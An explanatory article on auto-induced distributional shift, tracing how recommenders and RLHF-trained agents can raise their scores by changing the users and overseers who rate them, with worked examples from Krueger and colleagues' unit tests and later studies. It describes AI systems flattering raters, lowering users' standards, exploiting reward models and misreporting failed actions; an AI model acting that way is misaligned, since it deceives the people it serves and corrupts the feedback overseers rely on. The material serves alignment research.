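# Do recommender incentives carry over to advanced AI agents that can influence their own overseers?

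## Learners that change their own data, and agents trained on human feedback

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or products to show each user, typically by predicting what that user will click. Its designers commonly measure it by how often those predictions are correct. This score can rise because the system gets better at predicting users, but also because hard-to-predict users leave or the remaining users develop more predictable tastes. Machine-learning researchers call such changes in the users auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). Concern about ADS has since spread from recommenders to AI agents, because many agents learn from the ratings of people they can affect.

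### Two kinds of distributional shift

Much of machine learning assumes that every training example comes from one fixed source and that no example affects the next. (The shorthand is "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.) Distributional shift is a change in that source over time. In supervised learning, where a program learns to predict a label $y$ from an input $x$, the source is a joint probability distribution with two factors:

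$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, meaning that different people or things arrive. Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, meaning that the same person or thing now goes with a different label. Both often happen without the learner causing them. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives examples from lending. A model that grades applicants by income gradually becomes outdated as wages rise across the economy, which is covariate shift, while a sudden change in loan policy can produce concept shift.

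In a news recommender, $x$ is the reader who opens the page and $y$ is the article that the reader clicks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses this case to illustrate both kinds of shift. An outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. This is covariate shift, because the mix of visitors changes even if no individual changes their mind. Concept shift is a change in what a given reader clicks. Psychologists have found that people who have seen a false story before tend to judge it more accurate, an effect known as illusory truth. Krueger and colleagues presume that a reader who believes a story more will also be more interested in others like it. Repetition does not have this effect on claims as implausible as the world being a perfect cube.

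### Shifts that the learner causes

Distributional shift is auto-induced when the learner's own outputs cause it. The news recommender caused this kind of shift by choosing stories that attracted one group of readers and repelled another. The inputs to a crash-prediction program trained on summer driving also shift when the roads are snowy in winter, but that shift comes from the weather rather than the program's outputs.

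ADS can be exactly what the designers want. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alarm that warns drivers of imminent collisions. When a driver brakes in response and avoids the crash, the prediction turns out to be false, and the system's later data contains one fewer collision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example from medicine, where a timely prediction that someone will fall ill is useful because it gives people the chance to prevent the illness.

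In the bad case, a recommender gains by losing the users whose clicks are hard to predict. Suppose it predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for half of a site's visitors and 60% of the time for the other half, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If the second half leaves, accuracy rises to 90%, even though the recommender has not become better at predicting anyone. Newcomers then find an artificially uniform community, and those who do not fit in have a reason to leave too.

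ADS can cause harm even when the learner gains nothing from it. The 2020 paper cites a model that rated asthmatic patients as being at lower risk from pneumonia. The records showed this pattern because doctors had been treating asthmatics more aggressively. If a hospital trusted the model and treated them less aggressively, it would cause a harmful shift in which patients did worse and the model's predictions became less accurate. A recommender's shift, by contrast, raises the metric by which the designers judge the system. Krueger and colleagues call this a specification problem. The designers wanted the system to become more accurate by predicting better, but their metric counts accuracy however the system achieves it.

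### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

An agent, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is a program that acts in a series of steps. At each step $t$ it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward $r_t$. The rule that leads from observations to actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that actions which lead to more reward become more likely. Training often comes in episodes, stretches of activity with a beginning and an end, such as one game, one task or one conversation. The quantity to maximise is usually a discounted sum of rewards:

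$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

A reinforcement learning agent is supposed to change what it will encounter next. A chess program, for example, reaches better positions by playing well. Krueger and colleagues point out that designers of reinforcement learning normally encourage auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) as a way to improve performance. A blanket rule against ADS would therefore prohibit most useful behaviour, so anyone who worries about agents has to say which shifts are objectionable.

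Reward is simple to define for a video game that keeps score and hard to define for most things that people want done. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, mention a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg: a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Their remedy was to let people judge the behaviour and to train a second network, the reward model, to predict the judgements. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model assigned a number to every step in a clip, and the researchers fitted it so that the clips' totals, $R_1$ and $R_2$, would account for the contractors' choices:

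$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give even odds, and a one-point lead gives clip 1 a probability of about 73%. The agent trained on the reward model's numbers while the reward model kept adjusting to new comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the experiments with human raters took 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

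The formula has a term for each clip but none for the contractor. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, but they treated that rate as constant and didn't model the contractor's taste changing during the work. That was a sensible simplification for short clips of simulated robots.

The same approach, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard part of turning a language model into an assistant. Lambert (2025) describes the basic pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they sample new answers, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model to produce answers that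 score well. Here the language model is the policy and its answers are the actions.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only existing preference comparisons, from online RLHF, in which developers can collect more comparisons during training. In online training, an agent's earlier behaviour can in principle affect the feedback it receives later. This cannot happen within a single offline run because all the comparisons were made before the run began.

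### The overseer as part of the data

Christiano and colleagues called the person who compares the clips a "human overseer". The term now covers any person or system that produces the feedback an agent trains on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company released and then withdrew an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model, describes several kinds of overseer for one product. Ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks supplied one of the reward signals. In-house experts and a small sample of users tried out each candidate model before launch. Their judgments influence which version the company releases, whether or not those judgments enter the reward.

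Paid annotators, like the contractors of 2017, form another group. Lambert also covers automated graders, which include language models that act as judges, sometimes with a rubric written for the particular prompt, and programs that verify answers. A program that checks arithmetic has no preferences that an agent could change. Language model judges are less clear-cut because their developers may update them on new human judgements, and any change in the humans then carries over to the judge.

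Put ratings in the place of clicks and the recommender problem reappears. The input $x$ is now an answer together with the person who reads it, and $y$ is that person's rating. If dissatisfied users abandon an assistant, the remaining ratings come from a friendlier crowd, which is covariate shift. If a user who used to mark down flattery comes to enjoy it, the same answer earns a higher rating from the same person, which is concept shift. Where the assistant's own behaviour brought the change about, it is ADS. (Flattery that wins a good rating from a user whose standards stay as they were is a different thing, since it exploits the overseer without changing them.)

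Krueger and colleagues anticipated that the same problem can arise whenever human feedback is used in training, because a system can perform better by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Human feedback may therefore not fix specification problems, even though it lets people give low ratings to methods they dislike. Krueger and colleagues did not think designers should prevent every change in preferences, and gave good arguments and evidence as causes of change to allow.

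Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, wrote the overseer into the mathematics. The usual formal model of reinforcement learning has a single reward function $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $a$ the agent's action. They replace it with a family of reward functions $R_\theta$. The subscript $\theta$ is the person's "cognitive state", which takes in preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the agent does. The environment and the person then move together, according to the probabilities

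$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The action $a_t$ affects $\theta_{t+1}$, so an agent in this model can influence the standard by which the person will judge its next action. This may let the agent collect more reward over time.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries, which satisfies her more than continual encouragement to eat well. Alice goes back to eating badly and is genuinely content. She now endorses the result, though her earlier self might have been horrified by it and called it manipulation. The formal model does not settle which of her judgments should count, and the researchers doubt that there is a straightforward solution. But the example does show that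 an assistant can earn sincere high ratings while doing what its user asked it not to do.

The point has since appeared in general accounts of AI safety. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, names ADS as one of two alignment challenges that come from distributional shift, along with goal misgeneralization, in which a system pursues the wrong goal once circumstances differ from those of its training. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the shift can grow over successive rounds of training on altered preference data. This matters for offline training too, because users' ratings of one version of an assistant can become the fixed data set for the next.

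### Where the idea came from

David Krueger and his collaborators began this work in spring 2018 and presented it at a workshop on safe machine learning in 2019. Many researchers were already studying how to make systems trained offline cope with the distributional shift that follows when they go into use. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, raised a different worry, that certain ways of training a system online could give it a hidden incentive to cause the shift. The 2020 paper introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" and reported experiments in small artificial settings, where changing only the training procedure was enough to reveal such an incentive.

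Related research appeared at about the same time. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studied predictions that change what they predict, as when a forecast of light traffic draws drivers onto that road. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways such a predictor can reach low error. Learning means fitting the data as they stand, while steering means pushing the data towards a distribution that is easier to fit. ADS is somewhat broader, since it covers actions of any kind as well as predictions.

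### From recommenders to agents

In these accounts, some users are easier for the recommender to predict or please than others. Its recommendations can move users between these groups or off the site. The users it has changed then supply its next batch of data, and some part of the training process credits the earlier recommendation with the later gain.

An agent's training may share only some features of the recommender case. An agent has far less room to change a contractor who spends a few seconds comparing two short clips than a person who consults it every day for a year. An agent that learns from an old, fixed set of comparisons gets no feedback from the people it has influenced, at least until somebody collects a new set to train its successor. Even if an agent does get feedback from those people, its training may never connect their higher ratings with its earlier influence on them.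 Which features of the recommender case must an agent's training share for the incentive to carry over?

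## When a learner acts on an incentive to shift its data

A learner that would gain from changing its users may still never learn to change them. Whether it does depends on how training turns results into updates. Krueger and colleagues designed their 2020 experiments to find training procedures that make a learner more or less likely to learn this behavior. They first separated several claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "incentive".

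### Present, revealed, hidden and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* in a task if the behaviour would improve performance on the task's metric, whether or not any learner responds to the incentive. It is *revealed* to a particular learner if, with enough capacity and training, that learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if the learner would not do so with any amount of capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

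In the earlier example, half of the site's visitors are harder to predict than the rest. An incentive to drive that half away is present, because accuracy would rise if they left. It would be absent if both halves were equally predictable. If each training update depends only on whether the latest click matched the prediction, no update connects a recommendation with a visitor's failure to come back the next month, so the incentive stays hidden.

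Then the company launches twenty regional editions, each with its own recommender, and every month it overwrites the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. A recommender that lost its hard-to-predict readers by chance now scores well and gets copied. This reveals the incentive, even though the company hasn't changed the metric or the update rule. The recommenders may still not pursue it, because working out which articles repel which readers may be too hard, or because a stronger incentive, such as the one to predict better, may dominate.

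Researchers can observe whether a learner pursues an incentive, but not directly whether the incentive is hidden from the learner. If no readers leave, the incentive may be hidden, or the network may be too small, the training too short or the random seed unlucky. Krueger and colleagues dealt with this by making tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They called these tasks unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on one part of a program. In each task, a learner can improve either in the intended way or by shifting its data, and it fails if it does the second.

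Machine learning researchers routinely hide incentives. For example, a classifier would score better if it memorised the answers to its test questions, so researchers keep the test set out of the training data. Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding a behaviour, because a recommender with no revealed incentive to change its readers' tastes may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this risk of accidental change to giving the recommender an active incentive to keep tastes as they are, which would penalise natural changes too.

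### A bad prediction that makes the next round easier

The supervised learning test has no inputs at all. In each round the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, both with mean zero:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\,\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1)$$

The state $s$ is either 0 or 1. When $s = 1$, the first number varies from round to round with variance $\sigma^2$, and when $s = 0$, it is always 0. The learner's loss is its squared error, so the best prediction for both numbers in any single round is 0 in either state.

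The test's designers then let the learner influence the state. If its prediction for $y_2$ is above 0.5, the next round has $s = 0$, and otherwise it has $s = 1$. For any prediction $c$, the expected squared error on $y_2$ is

$$E[(y_2 - c)^2] = 1 + c^2$$

Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error in the current round, but it removes the variance of $y_1$ in the next round, which lowers the expected error there by $\sigma^2$. The total expected error falls whenever $\sigma^2 > 0.25$. With $\sigma = 1$, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected error of 2 per round, while one that always predicts just over 0.5 for $y_2$ has an expected error of about 1.25 from the second round on. If the next round's error counts only $\gamma$ times as much as the current round's, the condition becomes $\gamma\sigma^2 > 0.25$, which no amount of variance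 can satisfy when $\gamma = 0$.

Ordinary training doesn't produce this trade. The baseline learners used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts every prediction after each round in the direction that would have reduced that round's error. For $y_2$, these adjustments average out to a pull towards zero. The calculation leaves out the prediction's effect on the next state, so the incentive stays hidden, and the baseline learners passed the test.

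### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues based their reinforcement learning test on the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the agent has no opponent except its own previous move, which it cannot observe. The rewards are:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
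|---|---|---|
| **Agent defected last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Agent cooperated last step** | 1/2 | 0 |

Within either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. Within either column, having cooperated at the previous step earns 1 more than having defected. Defecting therefore gains 1/2 now and loses 1 at the next step. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ does better by cooperating if $\gamma > 1/2$, and an agent with $\gamma = 0$ does better by defecting.

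Suppose an agent defects in a fraction $p$ of steps. In the long run it has cooperated on the previous step in a fraction $1-p$ of cases, each worth 1. It cooperates on the present step equally often, at a cost of 1/2 each time, and every step carries a fixed charge of 1/2. Its average reward per step is therefore

$$(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{p}{2}$$

Constant cooperation earns 0 and constant defection earns −1/2 a step.

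An agent passes this test by defecting. Cooperation stands in for a shift in the data, since it gives up reward now to put the agent in a better position later. Training with $\gamma = 0$ is meant to prevent this. It is a case of myopic training, in which only the feedback on an action reinforces that action. A learner that responded only to present reward would have no incentive to shift its data, because a shift can only increase later reward.

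The agent's whole policy was one number, $\theta$, which a standard formula converted into a probability of defecting. The baseline training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. With $\gamma = 0$, defection always has the edge. Agents trained this way learned to defect, as the designers intended. (Krueger and colleagues also tried versions in which cooperating cost nothing or paid at once, to help tell a systematic lean towards the future from noise in the training.)

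### What population-based training added

In both tests, the baseline learners started to fail once the researchers added an outer loop, a slower selection process that runs around ordinary training (the inner loop). They mainly used population-based training (PBT). *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced PBT as a way to tune hyperparameters with less computation. Hyperparameters are settings that ordinary training does not change, such as the size of each update.

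PBT trains many copies of a network in parallel with different hyperparameters and periodically compares their performance. In the "exploit" step, a weak performer copies the weights and hyperparameters of a stronger one. In the "explore" step, PBT randomly changes the copied hyperparameters. Ordinary training then resumes. Jaderberg and colleagues reported better results with PBT on Atari games, StarCraft II, machine translation and image generation.

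They also pointed out that the score used for selection can differ from the quantity that the gradient updates optimise. For translation, they selected directly on BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because the outer loop can push towards what the designers care about when the gradient can't. The same freedom also means it can favour behaviour that the gradient would never produce.

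Every $T$ training steps, Krueger and colleagues used population-based training to replace the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and perturb every learner's learning rate. They scored each learner only on its loss or reward at the last step of the interval. The inner loop was as myopic as before, and the loss and rewards stayed the same. Yet learners in large populations now often predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, and agents often cooperated with their future selves.

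A short interval made failure more likely because it gave the outer loop more chances to act. So did a large population, up to 1,000 learners, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted member for PBT to copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each agent's initial $\theta$ was drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an agent began by defecting less than about 12% of the time only if its $\theta$ was below −2. About 2.3% of draws are that low, so a population of 1,000 would start with about 23 such agents, while most populations of ten would start with none.

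PBT can also encourage far-sighted behaviour directly because it copies weights, and it can copy a cooperative agent many times within one training run. A method that tunes only hyperparameters can encourage such behaviour only indirectly, by changing how the inner loop learns.

### Two ways for an outer loop to reward the future

The most obvious explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale. A defection gains 1/2 at once and loses 1 a step later, so a process that adds up rewards over several steps will favour cooperation even if each inner update accounts for only one step. In later terminology, the outer loop extends the incentivized episode, the span of consequences to which training updates respond, beyond the single step the designers intended.

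But PBT also revealed the incentive at $T = 1$, when it selected after every step on that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues proposed that selection here exploits a correlation. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated one step ago, because its policy has hardly changed, so it is probably in the better row of the table. One reward is therefore a noisy sign of the agent's long-run average, $-p/2$, and PBT can select on it without tracing any reward back to the action that caused it.

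Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate, with no inner training and a PBT interval of one step. All five earn 0. Agent A then switches to defection and earns 1/2, so PBT copies its policy onto agent B. On the next step, B defects and earns 1/2 because its last move was cooperation, while A earns −1/2 because its last move was defection. PBT now copies B's policy back onto A. They end the example here and describe the cycle as repeating. If it continues under their reward table, however, A and B both earn −1/2 on the next step because both have just defected, while the other three still earn 0. PBT then starts replacing the defectors' policies with cooperative ones, and a few steps later all five agents cooperate again.

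A lone cooperator among defectors, by contrast, earns −1 on its first step, the lowest reward in the table, and PBT overwrites it at once. So in this simplified setting, selection at $T = 1$ preserves cooperation that is already common much better than it creates it, which is another reason to expect the starting population to matter.

To test the two explanations, the researchers looked for algorithms that had one of the properties without the other. To isolate the longer time scale, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that ran REINFORCE on the summed reward of the last $T$ steps. Non-myopic behaviour appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1, as expected if summing over several steps was responsible. To isolate the correlation, they used an algorithm with no outer loop. These controls show that either property alone can produce a failure, but not how much each contributed when PBT combined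 them.

### Q-learning with no weight on the future

The algorithm without an outer loop was Q-learning. It keeps a running estimate, the Q-value, of how good each action is, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this test $\gamma$ was 0, so each estimate was the average immediate reward that had followed the action. The agent acted at random one time in ten.

This looks as myopic as REINFORCE, but the agent's own moves determine its data. If its previous move were equally often a cooperation and a defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But during a run of cooperation, each move after the first earns 0, and during a run of defection, each move after the first earns −1/2. These runs raise the average for cooperating and lower the average for defecting, so the two actions can end up looking equally good.

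When that happens, the agent's estimates for cooperating and defecting stay close to equal. An occasional random defection after cooperation earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. If that estimate becomes the higher one, the agent switches to defection and receives repeated rewards of −1/2, which lower the estimate until the agent switches back. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plotted, the agent continued to cooperate about 80 to 90% of the time, and both estimates stood near −0.07. This agrees with the formula above, since an average reward of $-p/2 = -0.07$ implies defection in 14% of steps and cooperation in 86%.

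The result is more fragile than those three runs suggest. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the original five, ten agents mostly cooperated and the rest learned to defect. Even this rate depended on a contrived start, in which the researchers gave each agent an invented memory of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2, and set its starting state to cooperative. Without this kind of initialisation, the agents always learned to defect. Once established, cooperation persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they had no proof that it would last forever.

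Later theory gives some reason to expect the hovering. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds agents for environments in which rewards or transitions depend directly on the agent's policy. It describes a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, in such environments, agents which learn the values of actions can converge only to "ratifiable" policies. Roughly, a policy is ratifiable if an agent that knew it was following the policy would have no reason to deviate. Constant cooperation fails this condition when $\gamma = 0$, because an agent sure that it had cooperated in the past would get 1/2 more reward by defecting now. If the theorem covers the hidden-state game of 2020, a Q-learner there could not converge to constant cooperation, but it could still fail the unit test indefinitely by cooperating most of the time.

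The Q-learning result shows that setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0 may not be enough to make a learner ignore the future. This removes later rewards from the update formula, but the learner's past behaviour can still affect the rewards that the formula averages.

### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a task closer to the one that had prompted the work, a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their type's interests. The recommender, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, learns to predict the click.

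Each recommendation changes the site in two ways. Let $g_x$ be the loyalty of users of type $x$, which sets how likely they are to be the next to arrive, and let $W_{x,a}$ be their interest in articles of type $a$. When a user of type $x$ sees article $a$ at the top, the simulation makes these updates:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,a}, \qquad W_{x,a} \leftarrow W_{x,a} + 0.003$$

It then rescales that type's interests to keep their overall size constant. The change in loyalty produces covariate shift, because types who like what they see come back more often. The change in interest produces concept shift. Interests always move toward whatever the recommender displayed, to imitate the illusory truth effect.

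ADS is therefore built into the simulation and occurs under any recommender. The researchers tested whether an outer loop would increase it. In each of 20 trials, they trained 20 recommenders, each on its own copy of the site with the same initial users, once with PBT and once without, using the same random seeds. PBT selected on accuracy every ten steps, and here it only copied learners, without changing their hyperparameters.

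With PBT, accuracy rose faster, but who used the site and what they liked also drifted faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the site.

Some of this extra drift might be a by-product of better recommendations, since users who like what they see return. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT caused less shift than the baseline when accuracy was below 60% and more when it was above. Krueger and colleagues concluded that only relatively strong performers could take advantage of the incentive.

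The threshold in the simulation is only weak evidence that more capable systems will do more to change people. All the recommenders had the same architecture, so "strong" here means accurate at the time of measurement. Accuracy is partly an effect of the shift, because a site with one type of user left is easier to predict than one with ten. The comparison at equal accuracy still indicates that PBT changed how recommenders reached a given score.

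The pattern held across other settings of the simulation as long as the user types began about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that if interests change too quickly, each recommender has to keep relearning its task and the outer loop has less steady pressure to exploit. Real users may not meet these conditions, and the researchers describe the simulation as an extremely crude representation of reality.

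### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Several learners train in parallel on separate copies of an environment, and each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the improvement goes to the next learner in that copy. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

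In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's reward then depends on its own move and the previous occupant's. Cooperating still lowers the agent's own reward by 1/2, but it now adds 1 to a rival's. Since PBT ranks learners against each other, cooperating hurts an agent's rank both by lowering its own score and by raising a competitor's.

Swapping reduced the undesirable behaviour in both unit tests to nearly the baseline level. It also worked on Q-learning, where no agent in the repeated experiments cooperated most of the time. The main exception was populations of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

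Context swapping failed in the simulated recommender. Combined with population-based training (PBT), it made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the shift, and without PBT it mainly hampered learning. The copies of the news site start out identical but drift apart as different recommenders act on them, so what a learner picks up on one copy is often wrong for the users of the next. Krueger and colleagues had not expected the technique to suit this environment and included the test for completeness.

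The failure matters because people are more like the drifting news sites than the fixed games. Human overseers differ from the start, and they may talk to each other, which breaks the method's assumption that the copies don't affect one another. If an assistant serves everyone from one set of weights, sending a user to a different instance each day would also fail to separate the instance that influences the user from the one that benefits, since both run the same policy and the same training run updates it. Designers have since looked for other ways to keep delayed benefits out of an agent's updates, including the approval-based method that David Lindner of Google DeepMind explained in an interview with Filan (2025).

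### How much small learners reveal about capable agents

The unit tests are strong evidence that knowing an agent's reward function and discount factor is not enough to predict which incentives its training will reveal. Krueger and colleagues kept the rewards the same and got the opposite behaviour by changing either the selection process around the learner or the algorithm inside it. The tasks are so small that there is little room for another explanation.

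We can't infer from these unit tests how often this would happen in the training of a capable agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner had to change only one parameter to shift its data, and doing so increased its reward on the next step. An assistant might have to influence its users over many conversations to make them more lenient, and the effect of any one conversation on later ratings could be hard to distinguish from noise. The outer loops in the unit tests also acted unusually often. Jaderberg and colleagues let each network train long enough for significant gradient-based learning before PBT acted on it again, whereas learners failed the unit tests most when the interval was shortest.

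Greater capability should matter most once an incentive is revealed. By definition, a learner that fails to pursue a revealed incentive lacks capacity, training or luck, and a more capable agent is less likely to fail for these reasons. By the same definition, extra capacity alone doesn't turn a hidden incentive into a revealed one. But the small learners had no model of how their environment worked and could not plan, so it is unclear how far results about them apply to agents that have such a model and can plan.

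Readers of *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how an AI system might come to care about results beyond its training episode, debated a version of this problem. The essay imagines 100 stamp-collecting agents that earn a reward each evening for the day's stamps. Every 50 days, an outer loop replaces the 50 worst agents with copies of the 50 best. This selection can favour an action that brings in stamps next week, which the daily rewards cannot do. One reader objected that the result would be an agent that repeats whatever used to produce stamps, not necessarily one that works out how to get the most. Another replied that an agent able to predict and plan would beat one that had to wait for experience, so selection should favour the planner. If the second reader is right, an outer loop around capable agents could produce an agent that looks for new ways to change its surroundings, which none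 of the 2020 learners could become.

The question arises even if developers don't run PBT on an assistant. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that engineers who adjust and rerun a training process act as an outer loop themselves, though perhaps too weakly to matter. As a rough estimate, choosing the best of eight candidate versions supplies at most three bits of selection, because $2^3 = 8$, and a company may do it only once per release. In the recommender simulation, PBT selected every ten steps, so it went through dozens of rounds before one user type took over.

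Choosing between versions can also favour influence on overseers, but only if the versions differ in that influence and the people scoring them have already been exposed to it. Scores from testers who use each version briefly, for the first time, don't reflect how it would affect them over a year, though ratings from long-standing users could.

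## How an agent's behaviour can reach its own later feedback

People use "manipulation" for two different things an agent might do to whoever rates it. An agent exploits an overseer when it gets a better rating for its current output from the overseer as they are, for instance by flattering them or hiding a mistake. It changes an overseer when it alters their beliefs, standards or preferences so that they rate later outputs higher. Exploitation raises the current rating, so any training on ratings can reinforce it. Changing the overseer raises later ratings, and training favours it for that reason only if those ratings somehow count towards the action that caused the change.

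### Three answers to the same question

Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan and asks whether it is good. The assistant could give a candid answer that the sales forecast is weak, give a flattering answer that praises the plan, or argue that forecasts are a waste of time because nobody can forecast sales. The third answer slightly disappoints the user, but from then on the user expects less and is easier to please. The table uses invented ratings from 0 to 1, and its last three columns add up the ratings that training credits to the answer.

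| Answer | Rating now | Each later rating | No later rating credited | One credited | Two credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Lowers the user's standards | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

If no later rating counts, flattery wins. Once one later rating counts, lowering the user's standards beats candour, and once two count, it beats flattery as well. In general, with $n$ later ratings credited in full, it beats flattery when

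$$0.6 + 0.9n > 0.9 + 0.7n, \quad \text{that is, when } n > 1.5$$

If training instead credits an infinite series of later ratings with discount factor $\gamma$, their weights sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Lowering standards then scores higher than candour when $\gamma > 1/3$ and higher than flattery when $\gamma > 0.6$. Candour never scores highest in this example, whatever the horizon.

In practice, the same behaviour can earn reward both now and later. Months of flattery may give a user a taste for it, so flattery might earn 0.9 now and 0.8 later. Training would reinforce it for the immediate 0.9 alone. The overseer would still change, even though the incentive to change them stayed hidden.

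*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists four familiar weaknesses of user ratings. People like answers that support their biases. They often rate an answer before its bad effects appear. They can't see everything an agent does, so an assistant can claim to have made a booking that failed. Some users reward harmful answers on purpose. An agent can exploit all of these weaknesses without changing anybody, though one that keeps agreeing with someone's biases may well strengthen them.

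An agent's output can affect its later training through its overseer only if the output reaches the overseer and changes how they rate, and their later ratings enter the training data. Common ways of training agents differ in how many of these steps they allow.

### Feedback that stays fixed during training

If developers fit a reward model to past judgements and then freeze it, the agent has nobody to influence during training, but it can still exploit the reward model.

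In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's chatbot, whose users can leave a heart, called a Love Reaction, on a message. Users do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers fitted a reward model to a million past examples to predict which messages would get a heart, then trained versions of a Llama language model on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of Love Reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The tone became more "positive and bubbly", and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much weight on hearts produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Training appears to have exploited the fact that users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly.

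If a bubblier chatbot makes its users freer with hearts, however, those hearts can shape the reward model that trains its successor.

Later effects can also enter a frozen reward model through the choice of label. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A ten-point rise in the share of messages with a heart went with 8% higher odds. They also mention whether a user comes back the next day as a possible signal. A reward model fitted to that signal, even if frozen during training, would favour answers that tend to bring people back the next day, whether because they were useful or because they made people dependent. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention are harder to model.

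Automated graders behave much like frozen reward models. When a program tests an agent's code, the agent can find gaps in the tests but cannot make them more lenient. The same is true of a language model judge until developers refit it to new human judgements.

### Annotators who come back

Developers often collect judgements in several rounds and train the model between rounds. If an annotator takes part in more than one round, the model's earlier answers can affect how that annotator judges its later ones. Someone who has read hundreds of long, confident answers may come to regard that style as normal and mark down a short answer that expresses doubt.

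Several features of annotation work weaken the effect. Annotators usually follow written guidelines, as Han and colleagues point out, and these give them a standard outside their own taste. The answers they rate rarely affect their own lives. A developer can also hire new annotators for each round, which stops the model's earlier behaviour from influencing later feedback through individual annotators. That behaviour could still influence feedback through the guidelines if the people who revise them have grown used to the model's style.

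Even when the same annotators return, their later ratings usually train a later version of the agent. Each rating is also attached to the answer the annotator has just read, so an earlier answer that changed the annotator gets no direct credit. Repeated annotation can therefore produce drift without giving the agent an incentive to seek it.

### Training on live users

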